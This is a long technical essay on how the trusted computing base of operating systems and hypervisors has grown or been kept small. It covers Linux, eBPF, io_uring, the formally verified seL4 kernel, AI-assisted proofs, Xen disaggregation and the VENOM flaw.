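Cimpanu describes the security products' move out of the kernel as a partial transition. CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer said that the platform would "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon's customers already had, which implies that the company will keep its driver. At least for now, Microsoft's new code makes the TCB larger on a PC that also runs CrowdStrike's driver.

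Microsoft's new code includes its own kernel driver. *WESP* (DbgMan, 2026), a pseudonymous researcher's account of reverse-engineering the platform, describes a driver written in Rust that reports 45 types of event. Security products supply rules, a library outside the kernel compiles them into a compact decision structure, and the driver evaluates them in the kernel. The driver can block the creation of a process or a change to the registry, or make a file operation fail. Windows checks which programs may connect to the driver, because anyone who could upload rules could block almost anything on the machine.

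As in CrowdStrike's arrangement, a kernel driver still acts on rules that arrive from outside. But security companies can now share one driver instead of each writing their own, and that driver does not contain their detection logic. A mistake in the rest of a vendor's product should crash only that product. The vendor no longer needs the power to overwrite kernel memory. It remains in the TCB for some policies, because a bad rule could still block a program that a hospital needs.

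Rust also helps, up to a point. Its compiler normally adds the check that CrowdStrike's interpreter lacked, so a program can't read past the end of a list undetected. But when the check fails, the program usually stops, and if it is a kernel driver, the whole machine may stop too. In 2025 researchers at the security company Check Point crashed Windows this way, using a part of the kernel's graphics code that Microsoft had rewritten in Rust. A crash is much better than letting an attacker take over the kernel, but it can still leave a hospital without working computers.

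### How Linux grew

No single decision in the growth of Linux was as visible as the one in NT 4.0. Linux was modeled on Unix, which Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie wrote at Bell Labs after the company left the Multics project in 1969. According to the textbook chapter *Security in Ordinary Operating Systems*, Unix had a much smaller code base than Multics at the time, ran faster and was easier to program. Its protections were meant to keep users safe from one another's mistakes, and assumed that the programs they ran were not malicious.

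Even then the kernel was only part of the TCB. Unix gives complete access to any program that runs as the administrator, "root". Some of these programs, such as the one that changes passwords, make security decisions. Others, including older file-transfer servers, ran as root only because part of their work required it. All of them are in the TCB, so line counts for the Linux kernel understate the amount of trusted code in a Linux system.

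Linus Torvalds released the first version of Linux in 1991. The usual line counts for Linux include comments, blank lines, and code for every type of machine it supports.

| Version | Year | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1991 | 10,000 |
| 1.0 | 1994 | 176,000 |
| 2.4 | 2001 | 3.4 million |
| 2.6 | 2003 | 5.9 million |
| 4.15 | 2018 | about 26 million |
| 5.11 | 2021 | 30 million |
| 6.14 (first test version) | 2025 | 40 million |

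The source grew about 4,000-fold in 34 years, doubling about every three years on average. Percentage growth has slowed a lot since the early versions, but the 14 million lines added between 2018 and 2025 are several times the total written in the first decade.

Biggs and colleagues compare their 2018 figure for Linux with an estimate of 60–65 million lines for the Windows kernel. *Security in Ordinary Operating Systems* gives a figure of 50 million lines for an earlier version of the entire Windows operating system, so the larger estimate probably includes a lot of code that runs outside the kernel. This is hard to confirm because Microsoft doesn't publish the source.

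Drivers made up about 60% of the Linux source in 2021, and the core kernel and processor-specific code made up about 14%. Any one machine loads only a few of the drivers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases, has estimated that a typical laptop uses about 2 million lines of kernel code and a Google Pixel phone about 3.2 million. The laptop figure was less than a tenth of the source at the time.

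Biggs and colleagues assume an optimistic rate of 0.5 bugs per thousand lines and estimate that the whole kernel has 13,000 bugs. At the same rate, the 2 million lines on a laptop would have 1,000. That figure is more relevant to the laptop's owner, but 1,000 bugs are still far too many for anyone to be confident that an attacker can't find one.

Attackers may still be able to use code that isn't loaded, however. Linux can load some modules automatically when a program requests an unusual feature. In 2017 Andrey Konovalov, then at Google, reported a flaw in Linux's code for DCCP, a network protocol that hardly anyone used. The flaw was more than eleven years old. On many systems an ordinary user could open a DCCP connection, which made the kernel load the module, and then use the flaw to become root. The laptop's TCB therefore lies somewhere between the code in memory and all the code a user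 can make the kernel load.

Attackers can sometimes reach a driver without an account on the machine. Biggs and colleagues describe a flaw in OZWPAN, a driver for certain wireless peripherals. A crafted packet could make the driver calculate a negative length, treat it as a very large number and copy far too much data into kernel memory.

### Growth through extensions: eBPF

Linux grew partly because its developers wanted to let outsiders add code safely. Suppose an administrator wants to count the network packets that arrive from each address. An ordinary program would have to copy every packet out of the kernel, which is slow. A kernel module would be fast, but one mistake in it could crash the machine. With eBPF, which Linux developers added in 2014, the administrator's tool gives the kernel a small program in a restricted instruction set, and the kernel checks the program before running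 it.

A component called the verifier does this by working through the paths the program could take. It records each value's type and the lowest and highest numbers the value could be. If the program reads from position *n* in a block of 64 bytes, the verifier must establish that *n* is always between 0 and 63. It must also establish that the program will finish. If it can't do both, it rejects the program, even if the program is harmless. Otherwise the kernel translates the program into machine code and runs it at full speed.

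When this works, thousands of lines of outside code can run in the kernel, and everyone has to trust the verifier and the translator instead of the code's authors. Programmers kept asking for more than the verifier would accept, such as longer programs, loops and calls to more kernel functions, and its developers kept extending it. The verifier's main source file grew from about 2,000 lines in 2014 to more than 20,000 a decade later.

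At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul showed that the eBPF verifier could miscalculate the range of a value after certain 32-bit operations. It could then accept an out-of-bounds value as safe and approve a program that could read and write kernel memory. After more flaws of this kind, the main Linux distributions stopped letting ordinary users load eBPF programs by default. Administrators can still load them, so the verifier now mostly protects machines from mistakes by people who already have full control.

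Security companies use eBPF on Linux for much the same purpose as the new Windows platform, and Falcon can run this way. In June 2024, a month before the Windows crash, Red Hat warned customers that one version of its Linux kernel could crash when Falcon started. The eBPF verifier is meant to make such crashes impossible, but moving a product's logic into checked code had not removed the risk that the verifier or the kernel functions behind it would fail.

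### Growth through speed: io_uring

Programs normally make a separate system call for each file read or write. On a fast disk or network, switching into the kernel and back can take up a noticeable part of the total time. io_uring, which Jens Axboe added to Linux in 2019, reduces the number of switches by having the program and the kernel share two queues. The program puts a batch of requests into one, and the kernel puts the results into the other.

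The first version of io_uring mostly read and wrote files. Developers soon added ways to open files, accept network connections, send messages and do much else, so that programs could do all their slow work through the queues. io_uring became a second route to many functions the kernel already offered through system calls, with complicated new code to track unfinished requests.

Google has unusually direct evidence of the harm this did, because it pays researchers who show that they have broken into a Linux kernel on its test machines. *Learnings from kCTF VRP's 42 Linux kernel exploits submissions* (2023) reported that 60% of the submissions used io_uring, and that Google had paid about $1 million for those alone. Google turned io_uring off in ChromeOS and on its own production servers, and blocked Android apps from using it.

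The 60% figure does not measure io_uring's share of all Linux flaws, because researchers looking for a reward tend to study new code and areas where others have recently succeeded. This hardly mattered for Google's decision, since real attackers can be expected to do the same.

io_uring also made some monitors less useful. Many Linux security tools watch system calls. When a program submits requests through the shared queue, such a tool may see that the program is using io_uring but not which files it is opening. In 2025 researchers at the security company ARMO demonstrated a malicious program that communicated with its operator and read files in this way without several well-known tools noticing. A monitor has to cover each new route into the kernel, so its own code tends to grow along with the kernel's.

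### The case for large kernels

Defenders of monolithic kernels, which run drivers, file systems and networking in privileged mode, usually begin with performance. An ordinary system call takes two mode switches, one into the kernel and one back. In a microkernel system, the request and the reply each pass through the kernel on the way to another process, which takes four mode switches and two process switches. In its white paper on NT 4.0, Microsoft called pure microkernels too slow to be commercially practical, and noted that commercial versions of Mach, the best-known microkernel of the time, kept their file systems and networking in the kernel. IBM lost about $2 billion on Workplace OS, which was built on Mach.

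This argument was stronger in 1996 than it is now. On modern hardware a round trip in L4 takes a fraction of a microsecond, which is short compared with the time most services spend on their work. QNX, a commercial microkernel system, is common in safety-critical equipment. But io_uring exists because some programmers found even one switch in each direction too slow, and they would probably object to the extra switches a microkernel needs. A microkernel could use shared queues too, but its designers would then face some of the same complexity.

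Microsoft also questioned what users would gain from a microkernel. It asked what practical difference there is between a machine that crashes when its file system fails and one that keeps running but can't reach its disk. This is a fair point about reliability, though a separate file system can sometimes be restarted. The argument fails for security, because an attacker who takes over a sound driver outside the kernel may control only the loudspeakers, while one who takes over a sound driver in the Linux kernel controls the whole machine.

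Hardware support is probably the stronger practical argument. People choose an operating system that works with their printer and graphics card. When drivers are part of the Linux source, a developer who changes an internal interface can update every driver that uses it at the same time, and the driver for an old device may keep working for years after the manufacturer stops supporting it. A microkernel needs just as many drivers, and it keeps them out of the TCB only if the hardware also limits which memory each device can reach, as Honeywell's extra module did for Scomp. Equivalent hardware did not become common in ordinary PCs until decades later.

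Other defences don't depend on the kernel's size. Linux and Windows place their code at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who finds a flaw doesn't know which addresses to target. Compilers add checks that detect some kinds of memory corruption. Google's syzkaller, a tool that tests the Linux kernel with unusual sequences of system calls, has found thousands of bugs since 2015. Linux also accepts drivers written in Rust. Engineers could add all of these to systems already used by billions of people, whereas a new kernel design would have required replacing or adapting much of the existing software.

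These measures remove bugs or make them harder to exploit, but they don't justify believing that no exploitable bugs remain. They also don't limit the damage from a successful attack, and a smaller kernel should help most with that. Biggs and colleagues estimated that 96% of the critical Linux flaws they studied would no longer be critical in a system based on a microkernel. Google used both approaches. It added experimental defences to its test kernels, and every submitted exploit that got past them used a flaw in io_uring. Google then blocked most programs from using io_uring.

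Owners of other Linux machines can do something similar by building a kernel without the features they don't need, but few do. Most use the kernel that comes with their distribution, which includes nearly every driver because its developers have to support everyone's hardware.

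## seL4: a kernel kept small enough to prove correct

A microkernel runs its drivers as ordinary processes, so adding support for a new network card does not enlarge the kernel. But microkernels were slow in the early 1990s. *L4 Microkernels* (Heiser and Elphinstone, 2016) reports that a one-way message between processes typically took about 100 microseconds. Some developers responded by moving core services back into the kernel.

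Jochen Liedtke, a researcher at the German institute GMD, had the same problem with his own system, L3, which ran mainly in schools and law practices. In 1993 he presented a radical redesign, later named L4, written entirely in assembly language. On the same 50 MHz processor, a short message took 115 microseconds in Mach and 5 in L4, according to Elphinstone and Heiser's *From L3 to seL4* (2013). The paper attributes the difference to Mach's "cache footprint". Mach used so much kernel code and data to handle a message that it pushed the programs' own code and data out of the cache (the processor's small, fast memory), and the processor then had to fetch them again. Liedtke made L4 faster partly by leaving things out of the kernel, whereas Microsoft made NT faster by moving graphics into its kernel.

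In 1995 Jochen Liedtke stated the rule that a feature may be in the kernel only if moving it outside, where people could write competing versions, would make it impossible to build what the system needs. Unlike Nibaldi's specification of the TCB, this rule has no exception for performance.

Heiser and Elphinstone, who helped design several L4 kernels, admit that no L4 designer has followed the rule strictly. Every L4 kernel contains a scheduler that chooses the next program to run by a fixed policy, because nobody has found a way to move that choice entirely outside the kernel without a large loss of speed. The rule has still had practical effects in seL4, a later L4 kernel, which leaves even memory management to ordinary processes. At start-up, seL4 gives all the free memory to the first process, and any process that wants a new thread must supply the memory the kernel needs to keep track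 of it. One program therefore can't exhaust the kernel's memory and bring down the others.

### The sizes of the L4 kernels

Biggs and colleagues describe the L4 kernels as almost constant in size over 20 years, from 6,000 lines in the original to 9,000 in seL4. The sizes in Heiser and Elphinstone's longer list vary more.

| Kernel | Origin | Lines of source |
|---|---|---|
| Original L4 | New | 6,400 |
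| L4/Alpha | New | 14,200 |
| L4/MIPS | New | 10,500 |
| Hazelnut | New | 10,800 |
| Pistachio | New | 23,000 |
| L4-embedded | Cut down from Pistachio | 9,000 |
| OKL4 3.0 | Developed from L4-embedded | 15,000 |
| Fiasco.OC | Developed from Fiasco, the oldest L4 code still maintained | 37,600 |
| seL4 | New | 10,200 |

These kernels ran on different processors, and the original and L4/Alpha were written entirely in assembly, so small differences in size mean little. Still, most of the small kernels were written from scratch. OKL4 was two-thirds larger than the kernel it came from. Fiasco.OC was the largest, and its developers had supported most versions of the L4 interface, often several at once. L4 kernels seem to have grown when people kept extending the same code, and the family's size looks so stable partly because researchers kept starting again. Even Fiasco.OC was only about a fiftieth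 of the size of the Linux kernel code that a typical laptop uses.

seL4 is the exception, because its developers have extended the same code since 2009 with little growth. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, counted 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly in the early version. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the kernel at 10,000–12,000 lines. Its developers had an extra reason to keep it small, which was that they had to prove it correct.

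### What the developers proved

Formal verification means producing a machine-checked proof that code, or a model of it, has a stated property. The main theorem about seL4 is functional correctness, which means that the C code does only what its specification allows. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team proved it.

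1. They wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation should do, without saying how.
2. They built a prototype in Haskell, a programming language that is easier to reason about than C. A tool translated it into a more detailed specification that included the data structures and algorithms.
3. They rewrote the prototype by hand in C, for speed.
4. They proved that the detailed specification behaves only in ways the abstract one allows, and then that the C code behaves only in ways the detailed one allows.

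A program called Isabelle/HOL checked each step of the proof. Most of the work was finding invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every kernel operation, such as "a queue of waiting threads contains only threads that are waiting". An operation may rely on hundreds of these facts and must preserve all of them. The team finished the proof on 29 July 2009.

Functional correctness rules out buffer overflows and crashes in the C code it covers, but a kernel could correctly implement a bad specification. So the team also proved that the specification enforces integrity (a program can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (it can't learn data without permission). Separate tools showed that the compiled program matches the C source. This deals with the compiler trap door that Anderson, Karger and Schell worried about, at least for the kernel.

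The verified kernel is still in the TCB because every policy on the machine depends on it, although Heiser writes that verification takes it "out of the TCB". The proof does make the kernel trustworthy in Schneider's sense.

### What the proof cost

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
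| Proof from abstract to detailed specification | 8 |
| Proof from detailed specification to C | 3 |
| Integrity and confidentiality proofs | 4.1 |
| Checking the compiled program | 2 |

Klein and colleagues calculate that the kernel and its correctness proof cost $362 per line, or a little over $3 million in all. That was less than the industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for code certified at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, the international successor to the Orange Book. Even the highest level did not require a proof about the code. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of the same kind to need 8 person-years instead of 22.7, because the tools already existed.

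However, Heiser says that the effort of proving code correct grows with the square of the size of its specification. If specifications grow in proportion to code, the 2 million lines of Linux that a laptop uses would need about 55,000 times as much work as seL4's 8,500, or about 600,000 person-years. Nobody would attempt the proof in one piece, and dividing a system into independent modules reduces the total work. But a microkernel is hard to divide because its few functions depend heavily on one another. According to Heiser and Elphinstone, proving even 9,000 lines correct pushed the limits of what was possible.

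Proof also added work to each change. A local optimisation that took one day to write took two or three days to verify. Verifying the fast path for short messages took five months and exposed several rare errors. Fixing them slowed a message from 224 processor cycles to 259. Further tuning brought the verified version down to 227 cycles, but the best unverified version took 188.

### Where the assumptions failed

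A proof about C code relies on things outside the C code. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them:

- about 340 lines of hand-written assembly on Arm, and a similar amount on other processors, are correct
- about 1,200 lines of boot code leave the machine in the right initial state
- the hardware works as its formal model predicts, and the kernel manages its caches properly
- devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave themselves
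- for confidentiality only, secrets do not leak through timing

People review this code by hand and have missed bugs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) reports a fix for a critical flaw on 32-bit Arm processors. A program could keep a reference to a page of memory that was no longer in use, then crash the kernel by asking it to perform cache maintenance on that page. The flaw was in all previous versions, including verified ones, because the proofs assumed that cache maintenance was done correctly. The release also fixed a leak of one register's contents when the kernel switched between certain threads, which affected verified versions for a similar reason.

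The worst flaw in that release was in an unverified version for x86 processors. A virtual machine and the program managing it could together run arbitrary code inside the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) had already fixed another flaw in the unverified x86 virtualisation code. That flaw could crash the kernel and had survived from version 4 to version 13. None of these flaws contradicts a theorem about seL4, but they show that "seL4 is verified" is too vague for a buyer to rely on, because whether it is true depends on the processor and the settings.

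Verified versions also arrive late. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in August 2026, more than two years after the correctness proof. In June it finished the first correctness proof for the version of seL4 that guarantees processor time to urgent tasks. This proof applies to the RISC-V processor design. That version added the kernel's largest new feature, and trying to prove it correct exposed several bugs. The proofs still cover only one processor core, although a version that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core is in progress.

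### What a real system still has to trust

seL4 controls access with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each give the right to use a particular object in particular ways. Suppose that a program on seL4 needs to read a confidential file and has no capability for any channel that leads to the network. It can't send the file out, however badly its authors wrote it. This is the confinement that the office laptop lacked.

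The rule "this file must not leave the machine" then depends on the code that hands out capabilities. The first process starts with control of all free memory and can give other processes access to one another, so a mistake there can undo the isolation even if the kernel is correct. The rule also depends on the behavior of any process with access to both the file and the network.

Drivers are harder to exclude, because many devices can write directly to memory, as they could on the PDP-11. The seL4 Foundation says the proof holds only if the drivers of such devices are verified too. An IOMMU, the modern equivalent of the module Honeywell built for Scomp, can instead confine each device to its own part of memory. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), the UNSW researchers are still working on a clean model of how seL4 should support IOMMUs.

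The drivers can at least be small. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, has an Ethernet driver of 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. Heiser reports that a second-year student wrote the LionsOS driver. If no native driver exists, LionsOS can run a Linux driver inside a copy of Linux in a virtual machine. This saves a lot of work, but any task that relies on that driver has Linux in its TCB again.

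At the 2026 summit, Daniel Schwyn of the hosting company Neutrality proposed moving decisions about memory and other resources from seL4's boot code into a separate program that runs earlier. This would fit Liedtke's rule and make the boundary of the proof clearer, but the moved code would remain in the TCB because the kernel would still rely on that program's output.

### How many Linux flaws a microkernel would have stopped

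Biggs and colleagues tried to measure the benefit of this design. They took all 115 Linux flaws rated critical by late 2017, those scoring at least 9 out of 10 for ease of attack and harm. They then imagined an operating system built on seL4 with all of Linux's functions, running a bug-free application that needed a network, storage and a display. For each flaw, two of the three authors independently judged the worst it could do to that application, and the third settled disagreements. They could classify 112 of the 115 flaws.

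| Effect of the flaw in the imagined system | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, with any microkernel | 33 | 29% |
| None, if the microkernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| An attacker can only stop a service | 19 | 17% |
| An attacker can still read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
| As serious as before | 5 | 4% |

The flaws in the last row include one in a phone's touchscreen driver. Even if the driver ran outside the kernel, it would still need the internal connection to the touchscreen, and an attacker could use that connection to replace the phone's unsigned start-up software. The attacker would then control the machine before seL4 began to run.

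The paper's headline figure is that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical, but this includes the 43 that would still expose some data. If an attacker copies a user's files through a faulty file system, the user may not care that the attacker failed to take over the kernel. A better measure of the design's value is the 57% of flaws it would eliminate or reduce to a loss of service.

All three judges worked where seL4 was developed, and Heiser was one of its designers. The paper does not report how often they disagreed. Some of their choices depended on how careful they assumed the application's programmers were. When they discuss a flaw in the ext4 file system, for example, they rate it as a threat only to availability, because the application could have encrypted its files. In their full list, they also rate it as a threat to confidentiality and integrity.

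The study also compared real Linux, with bugs found over decades, to an imaginary seL4-based system that was assumed to have no new bugs of its own and to give each component only the privileges it needs. Some of the study's other choices did count against microkernels, such as treating control of the display as a serious compromise. Its estimated statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points is roughly right for 112 independent flaws. But 74 of the 115 flaws date from 2016 or 2017, and 12 with nearly consecutive numbers received identical ratings, so many probably came in related batches, which would make the uncertainty larger. The result is good evidence that isolation would have helped with many Linux flaws, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

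### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, a proof like seL4's required a small system and a team of specialists. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its language model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in work with the verification company Theorem. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct. They total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 1.5 million per library on average. All the proofs about seL4 together come to "well over a million" lines.

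Proof length is a poor guide to difficulty here, because a model doesn't have to keep its proofs short and compiled code needs more steps than C. A security property also differs from functional correctness, since a compression library can be free of memory errors and still return the wrong data. People can believe the result without reading 180 million lines, but they have to trust the program that checks the proofs, the model of the processor and the statement of what Claude proved.

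*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, presented at the OSDI conference in 2026, combined language models with Isabelle's automatic tools and proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from the seL4 proofs. That percentage doesn't measure how much of the original work AI could have done, because researchers had already chosen the invariants and broken the argument into theorems. Establishing invariants took 80% of the effort in the larger part of the correctness proof. The seL4 proofs have also been public since 2014, so the models' training data may have included some of the answers.

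AI can also find bugs by attempting an informal proof, which no program checks. The model tries to argue in ordinary language that the code always obeys some rule, and looks for the step where the argument fails. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports on an Anthropic test with 21 known logic errors. When researchers told the model which rule each program broke, this method found all 21. Fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, found one. Without the hint, the proof method found 8, and a plain review of the code by the model found 11.

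Anthropic also tried the method on the eBPF verifier, the part of Linux that decides which outside programs may run in the kernel. It found more than a hundred correctness violations. One had been there since 2020 and let a local user gain higher privileges, because the verifier applied a rule about null pointers to a 32-bit comparison where it didn't hold. Many of the others may be harmless. The kernel's developers are now fixing the errors. Unlike a machine-checked proof, an informal argument can't show that none remain.

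seL4 has benefited from the same kind of help. For version 17.0.0, its developers audited the code in verified versions that the proofs do not cover, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems fixed in that release.

### Does a verified kernel still have to be small?

The labour of writing proofs is becoming a weaker reason to keep a kernel small, but other reasons remain. Somebody has to decide what the kernel should do and check that the specification matches, and a specification of everything Linux does would be far too long for anyone to check. A team could instead prove just a few security properties of a large kernel, which would be much better than nothing, but it would have to be sure it had chosen the right ones. New features that use the hardware directly also tend to add assembly code and assumptions outside the proof, where the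 flaws of 2026 were.

The work of repairing proofs has also restrained seL4's developers. Klein and colleagues describe how the kernel team tried changes in a separate version and added them to the main one only after talking to the verification team, which would have to repair every affected proof. If an AI model could make those repairs overnight, the developers would have less reason to refuse requests for more speed or another feature. Windows and Linux grew as their developers accepted such requests. A larger seL4 could still match its specification, but its users would have a longer specification to check.

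Proofs that take little effort to produce might do more good outside the kernel. Most LionsOS components have fewer than 500 lines, and seL4 isolates them from one another, so people or models can verify them one at a time. Engineers at the company Galois have already verified an existing Ethernet driver written in C. But they had to infer the device's behavior from its manufacturer's datasheet, and Liam Murphy of UNSW warns that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. His group is instead deriving specifications from the hardware designs, which it can do because it works with an open-source chip.

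## Xen and cloud hypervisors: small cores that depend on large helpers

A microkernel needs new drivers and often new applications, while a hypervisor can isolate the software people already have. Digital showed this with its VAX kernel. Hypervisors became a large business in the 2000s, as hosting companies began renting shares of one machine to customers who had no reason to trust one another.

The argument for trusting such a machine was that its hypervisor was small. In *Reducing the Trusted Computing Base*, Lie (2005) estimated that an application on an ordinary computer depends on millions or tens of millions of lines of code, including the operating system and unrelated programs. A hypervisor has tens of thousands. Moving the application into its own virtual machine adds the hypervisor to its TCB and removes the unrelated programs, but the application still depends on the operating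 system there. Lie therefore proposed running only the security-critical part of the application in the virtual machine, on a minimal operating system of about 10,000 lines, which would make the TCB about 100 times smaller.

Most customers took only the first step and ran a full copy of Linux or Windows in each virtual machine. Lie also assumed in the estimate that a hypervisor needs no other privileged software, but Xen did.

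### What a Xen guest had to trust

Researchers at the University of Cambridge released the Xen hypervisor in 2003. It has no drivers for disks or network cards and can't create a virtual machine, or "guest", by itself. A privileged virtual machine called the control domain, or "Dom0", runs a full copy of Linux to operate these devices and create guests.

When an administrator starts a new guest, the domain builder, a program in the control domain, reads the guest's kernel from disk and requests memory from Xen. It copies the kernel into that memory, sets up the guest's page tables and starts its virtual processor. The builder must therefore be able to write into another virtual machine's memory. Xen's designers kept this complicated code out of the hypervisor to keep it small.

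*Improving Xen Security through Disaggregation* (Murray, Milos and Hand, 2008) describes how Xen's domain builder enlarged every guest's TCB. The builder was part of a management program written in Python, so every guest depended on the Python interpreter. The builder also reached guests' memory through a driver that any program with administrator rights could open. Each guest's TCB therefore included any program the administrator might run.

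Murray and colleagues give an example in which no component malfunctions. A guest checks that the machine started with approved software, then decrypts a secret. The administrator later starts a new program in the control domain, and that program searches the guest's memory until it finds the secret. The guest's check was accurate when it ran, but the TCB has since changed.

### Moving the domain builder out

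Murray and colleagues moved the builder into its own small virtual machine running MiniOS, a minimal operating system with no disk drivers or file systems. They then stopped programs in the control domain from accessing other guests' memory. Their line counts for Xen 3.1 on 32-bit PCs show how the TCB changed.

| Component | Lines | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Xen hypervisor | 101,000 | Stayed |
| Control domain's Linux kernel | 1.5 million | Stayed |
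| Linux drivers | up to 2.4 million | Stayed |
| C library | 705,000 | Removed |
| Python | 360,000 | Removed |
| Management program and its library | 29,000 | Removed |
| New domain builder | 9,700 | Added |

The change removed about 1.1 million lines of code from the TCB. This reduced the TCB by 21%, from 5.1 million lines to 4.0 million, if all drivers are counted, and by 40% if none are. The hypervisor, which people cited when they called Xen small, made up 2–4% of the original total.

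The improvement was larger than the line count suggests. Before the change, nobody could list the TCB's contents, because they depended on the administrator's future choices. Afterwards, a guest's owner could check a fixed set of software when the machine started. The new builder got its files from the control domain, so the administrator could still supply a tampered guest kernel, but a measurement taken during the build would reveal the substitution.

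Murray and colleagues chose to move the whole process of building a guest into the trusted virtual machine, which left a single function for untrusted programs to call. The smallest possible builder would have contained only two operations, one to map a guest's memory and one to set its processor registers. But those operations are so flexible that the code checking each request would have been almost as complicated as the code left outside. The team argued that mistakes in checking untrusted input are especially dangerous, and that a larger TCB is acceptable if it makes the interface simpler.

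The Linux kernel stayed in the TCB because it controlled the physical devices, and most PCs in 2008 had no IOMMU to keep those devices out of the guests' memory. Murray and colleagues expected the kernel to leave once IOMMUs became common. They also gave up some debugging tools, which worked by reading guests' memory.

### Xoar

Three years later, researchers in Canada, at Citrix and at the US National Security Agency divided up the rest of the control domain. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Colp, Nanavati and colleagues describe the result, Xoar, which splits the control domain into nine kinds of virtual machine. One drives the network card, another drives the disk, and a third builds guests. Each gets only the privileges its job requires, and an IOMMU stops the drivers' devices from accessing other memory.

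"Breaking Up is Hard to Do", a 2011 paper on Xen, considers attacks by one customer on another and assumes that the hosting company's administrators are honest. Of 23 reported Xen flaws that a guest could exploit, 21 were in services in the control domain and only two in the hypervisor. Fourteen were in the code that imitates hardware devices.

Colp and colleagues report that Xoar reduced the TCB from Linux's 7.6 million lines to the new builder's 13,500. Both versions also need the hypervisor, which Colp and colleagues count at 280,000 lines, so the full TCB shrank from about 7.9 million lines to 294,000, a factor of 27. Their hypervisor figure is nearly three times that of Murray and colleagues, and *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024), a paper on computing with encrypted data, gives 200,000. Xen is unlikely to have grown and then shrunk that much, so the three counts probably cover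 different code.

The smaller TCB applies to the rule that no guest may take over another guest or the whole machine. If the rule is that nobody may read a guest's network traffic, the TCB includes the virtual machine that drives the network card, which runs Linux. The guest can remove that virtual machine from the TCB, at least for secrecy, by encrypting the traffic.

Xoar also limits how long code stays exposed. The virtual machines that start the computer and set up its hardware shut down permanently before any customer's guest starts. Others return regularly to a saved clean state, so an attacker who takes one over must soon do it again to keep control. Restarting the network driver every ten seconds cut download speed by 8%, and restarting it every second cut it by 58%. Without restarts, network throughput fell by 1–2.5%, disk throughput barely changed, and compiling Linux took less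 than 1% longer.

According to Colp and colleagues, Xoar would have contained all the known attacks except the two on the hypervisor. They count an attack as contained even if it compromises a disk driver and harms every guest that shares it, and they chose Xoar's design after studying these same flaws. The result for the 14 flaws in device emulation is still convincing, because a guest that takes over its device emulator in Xoar gains power only over itself.

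Xen never adopted Xoar's full design as its standard arrangement, and a normal installation still has one large control domain. Changing this was difficult partly because code throughout Xen was written for a single control domain. Many access checks, for example, only tested whether a request came from virtual machine number 0. Administrators can still put drivers and device emulators in separate virtual machines, an option that predates Xoar and that Qubes OS, a security-focused desktop system, relies on.

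### NOVA

NOVA, which Udo Steinberg and Bernhard Kauer presented in 2010, used a new hypervisor instead of building on Xen's code. Steinberg (2009) expected that splitting the virtualisation software into small parts, each with minimal privileges, could shrink the TCB at least tenfold. In the 2010 paper, Steinberg and Kauer counted about 9,000 lines of code in the hypervisor, 7,000 in the environment around it and 20,000 in the virtual-machine monitor, the program that imitates a PC for a guest. They also reported that NOVA performed better than the other systems of the time that could run unmodified guests.

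In NOVA, each guest has its own monitor, which runs without special privileges, so a flaw there should harm only that guest. Other parts of the early system were less separated. TU Dresden's *NUL*, which describes NOVA's early software outside the hypervisor, reports that the disk and graphics drivers were linked into the same program that divided memory and processors among the guests.

Colp and colleagues objected that NOVA had become small by giving up hardware support, because it needed its own drivers. In 2011 it also could not run Windows and had few management tools. NOVA has since gained users, though far fewer than Xen. *Using the NOVA Microhypervisor for Trusted Computing at Scale* (Steinberg, 2024) describes a commercial product built on NOVA whose guests include Windows. NOVA's project page also lists Sculpt OS, a desktop system that uses NOVA as its default kernel.

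### A flaw in the floppy-disk controller

Some guest operating systems are written for ordinary PC hardware rather than for a hypervisor. Xen and KVM, a hypervisor built into Linux, usually provide that hardware through QEMU, a program that imitates disks, network cards and many older devices. In May 2015 Jason Geffner of CrowdStrike announced a flaw in QEMU's imitation floppy-disk controller and named it VENOM.

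A guest sends the controller commands one byte at a time, and QEMU stores the bytes in a 512-byte buffer. QEMU should return to the start of the buffer after each command, but for two commands it did not always do so. A guest could then keep sending bytes and overwrite QEMU's memory past the end of the buffer. An attacker could use this to run code in QEMU and perhaps take over the host. The attack required administrator rights inside the guest, which cloud customers normally have.

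The faulty code dated from 2004. Hardly anyone still used floppy disks in 2015, but QEMU gave ordinary PC guests a floppy controller by default, and removing the virtual drive from a guest's settings did not remove the controller. Xen guests that did not use QEMU were safe. If a guest's QEMU ran in a separate virtual machine, other guests on the same host were mostly safe too, because an attacker who took over that QEMU still could not reach them.

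Before VENOM, Insinuator's *analysis of hypervisor breakouts* (2013) had noted how many published escapes used functions outside the core hypervisor, including a 2012 buffer overflow in VMware's floppy driver. A line count for Xen or KVM alone would have excluded the floppy controller code that contained the VENOM flaw. It also would not have shown the benefit of deleting that code, a change few customers would have noticed.

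### Firecracker

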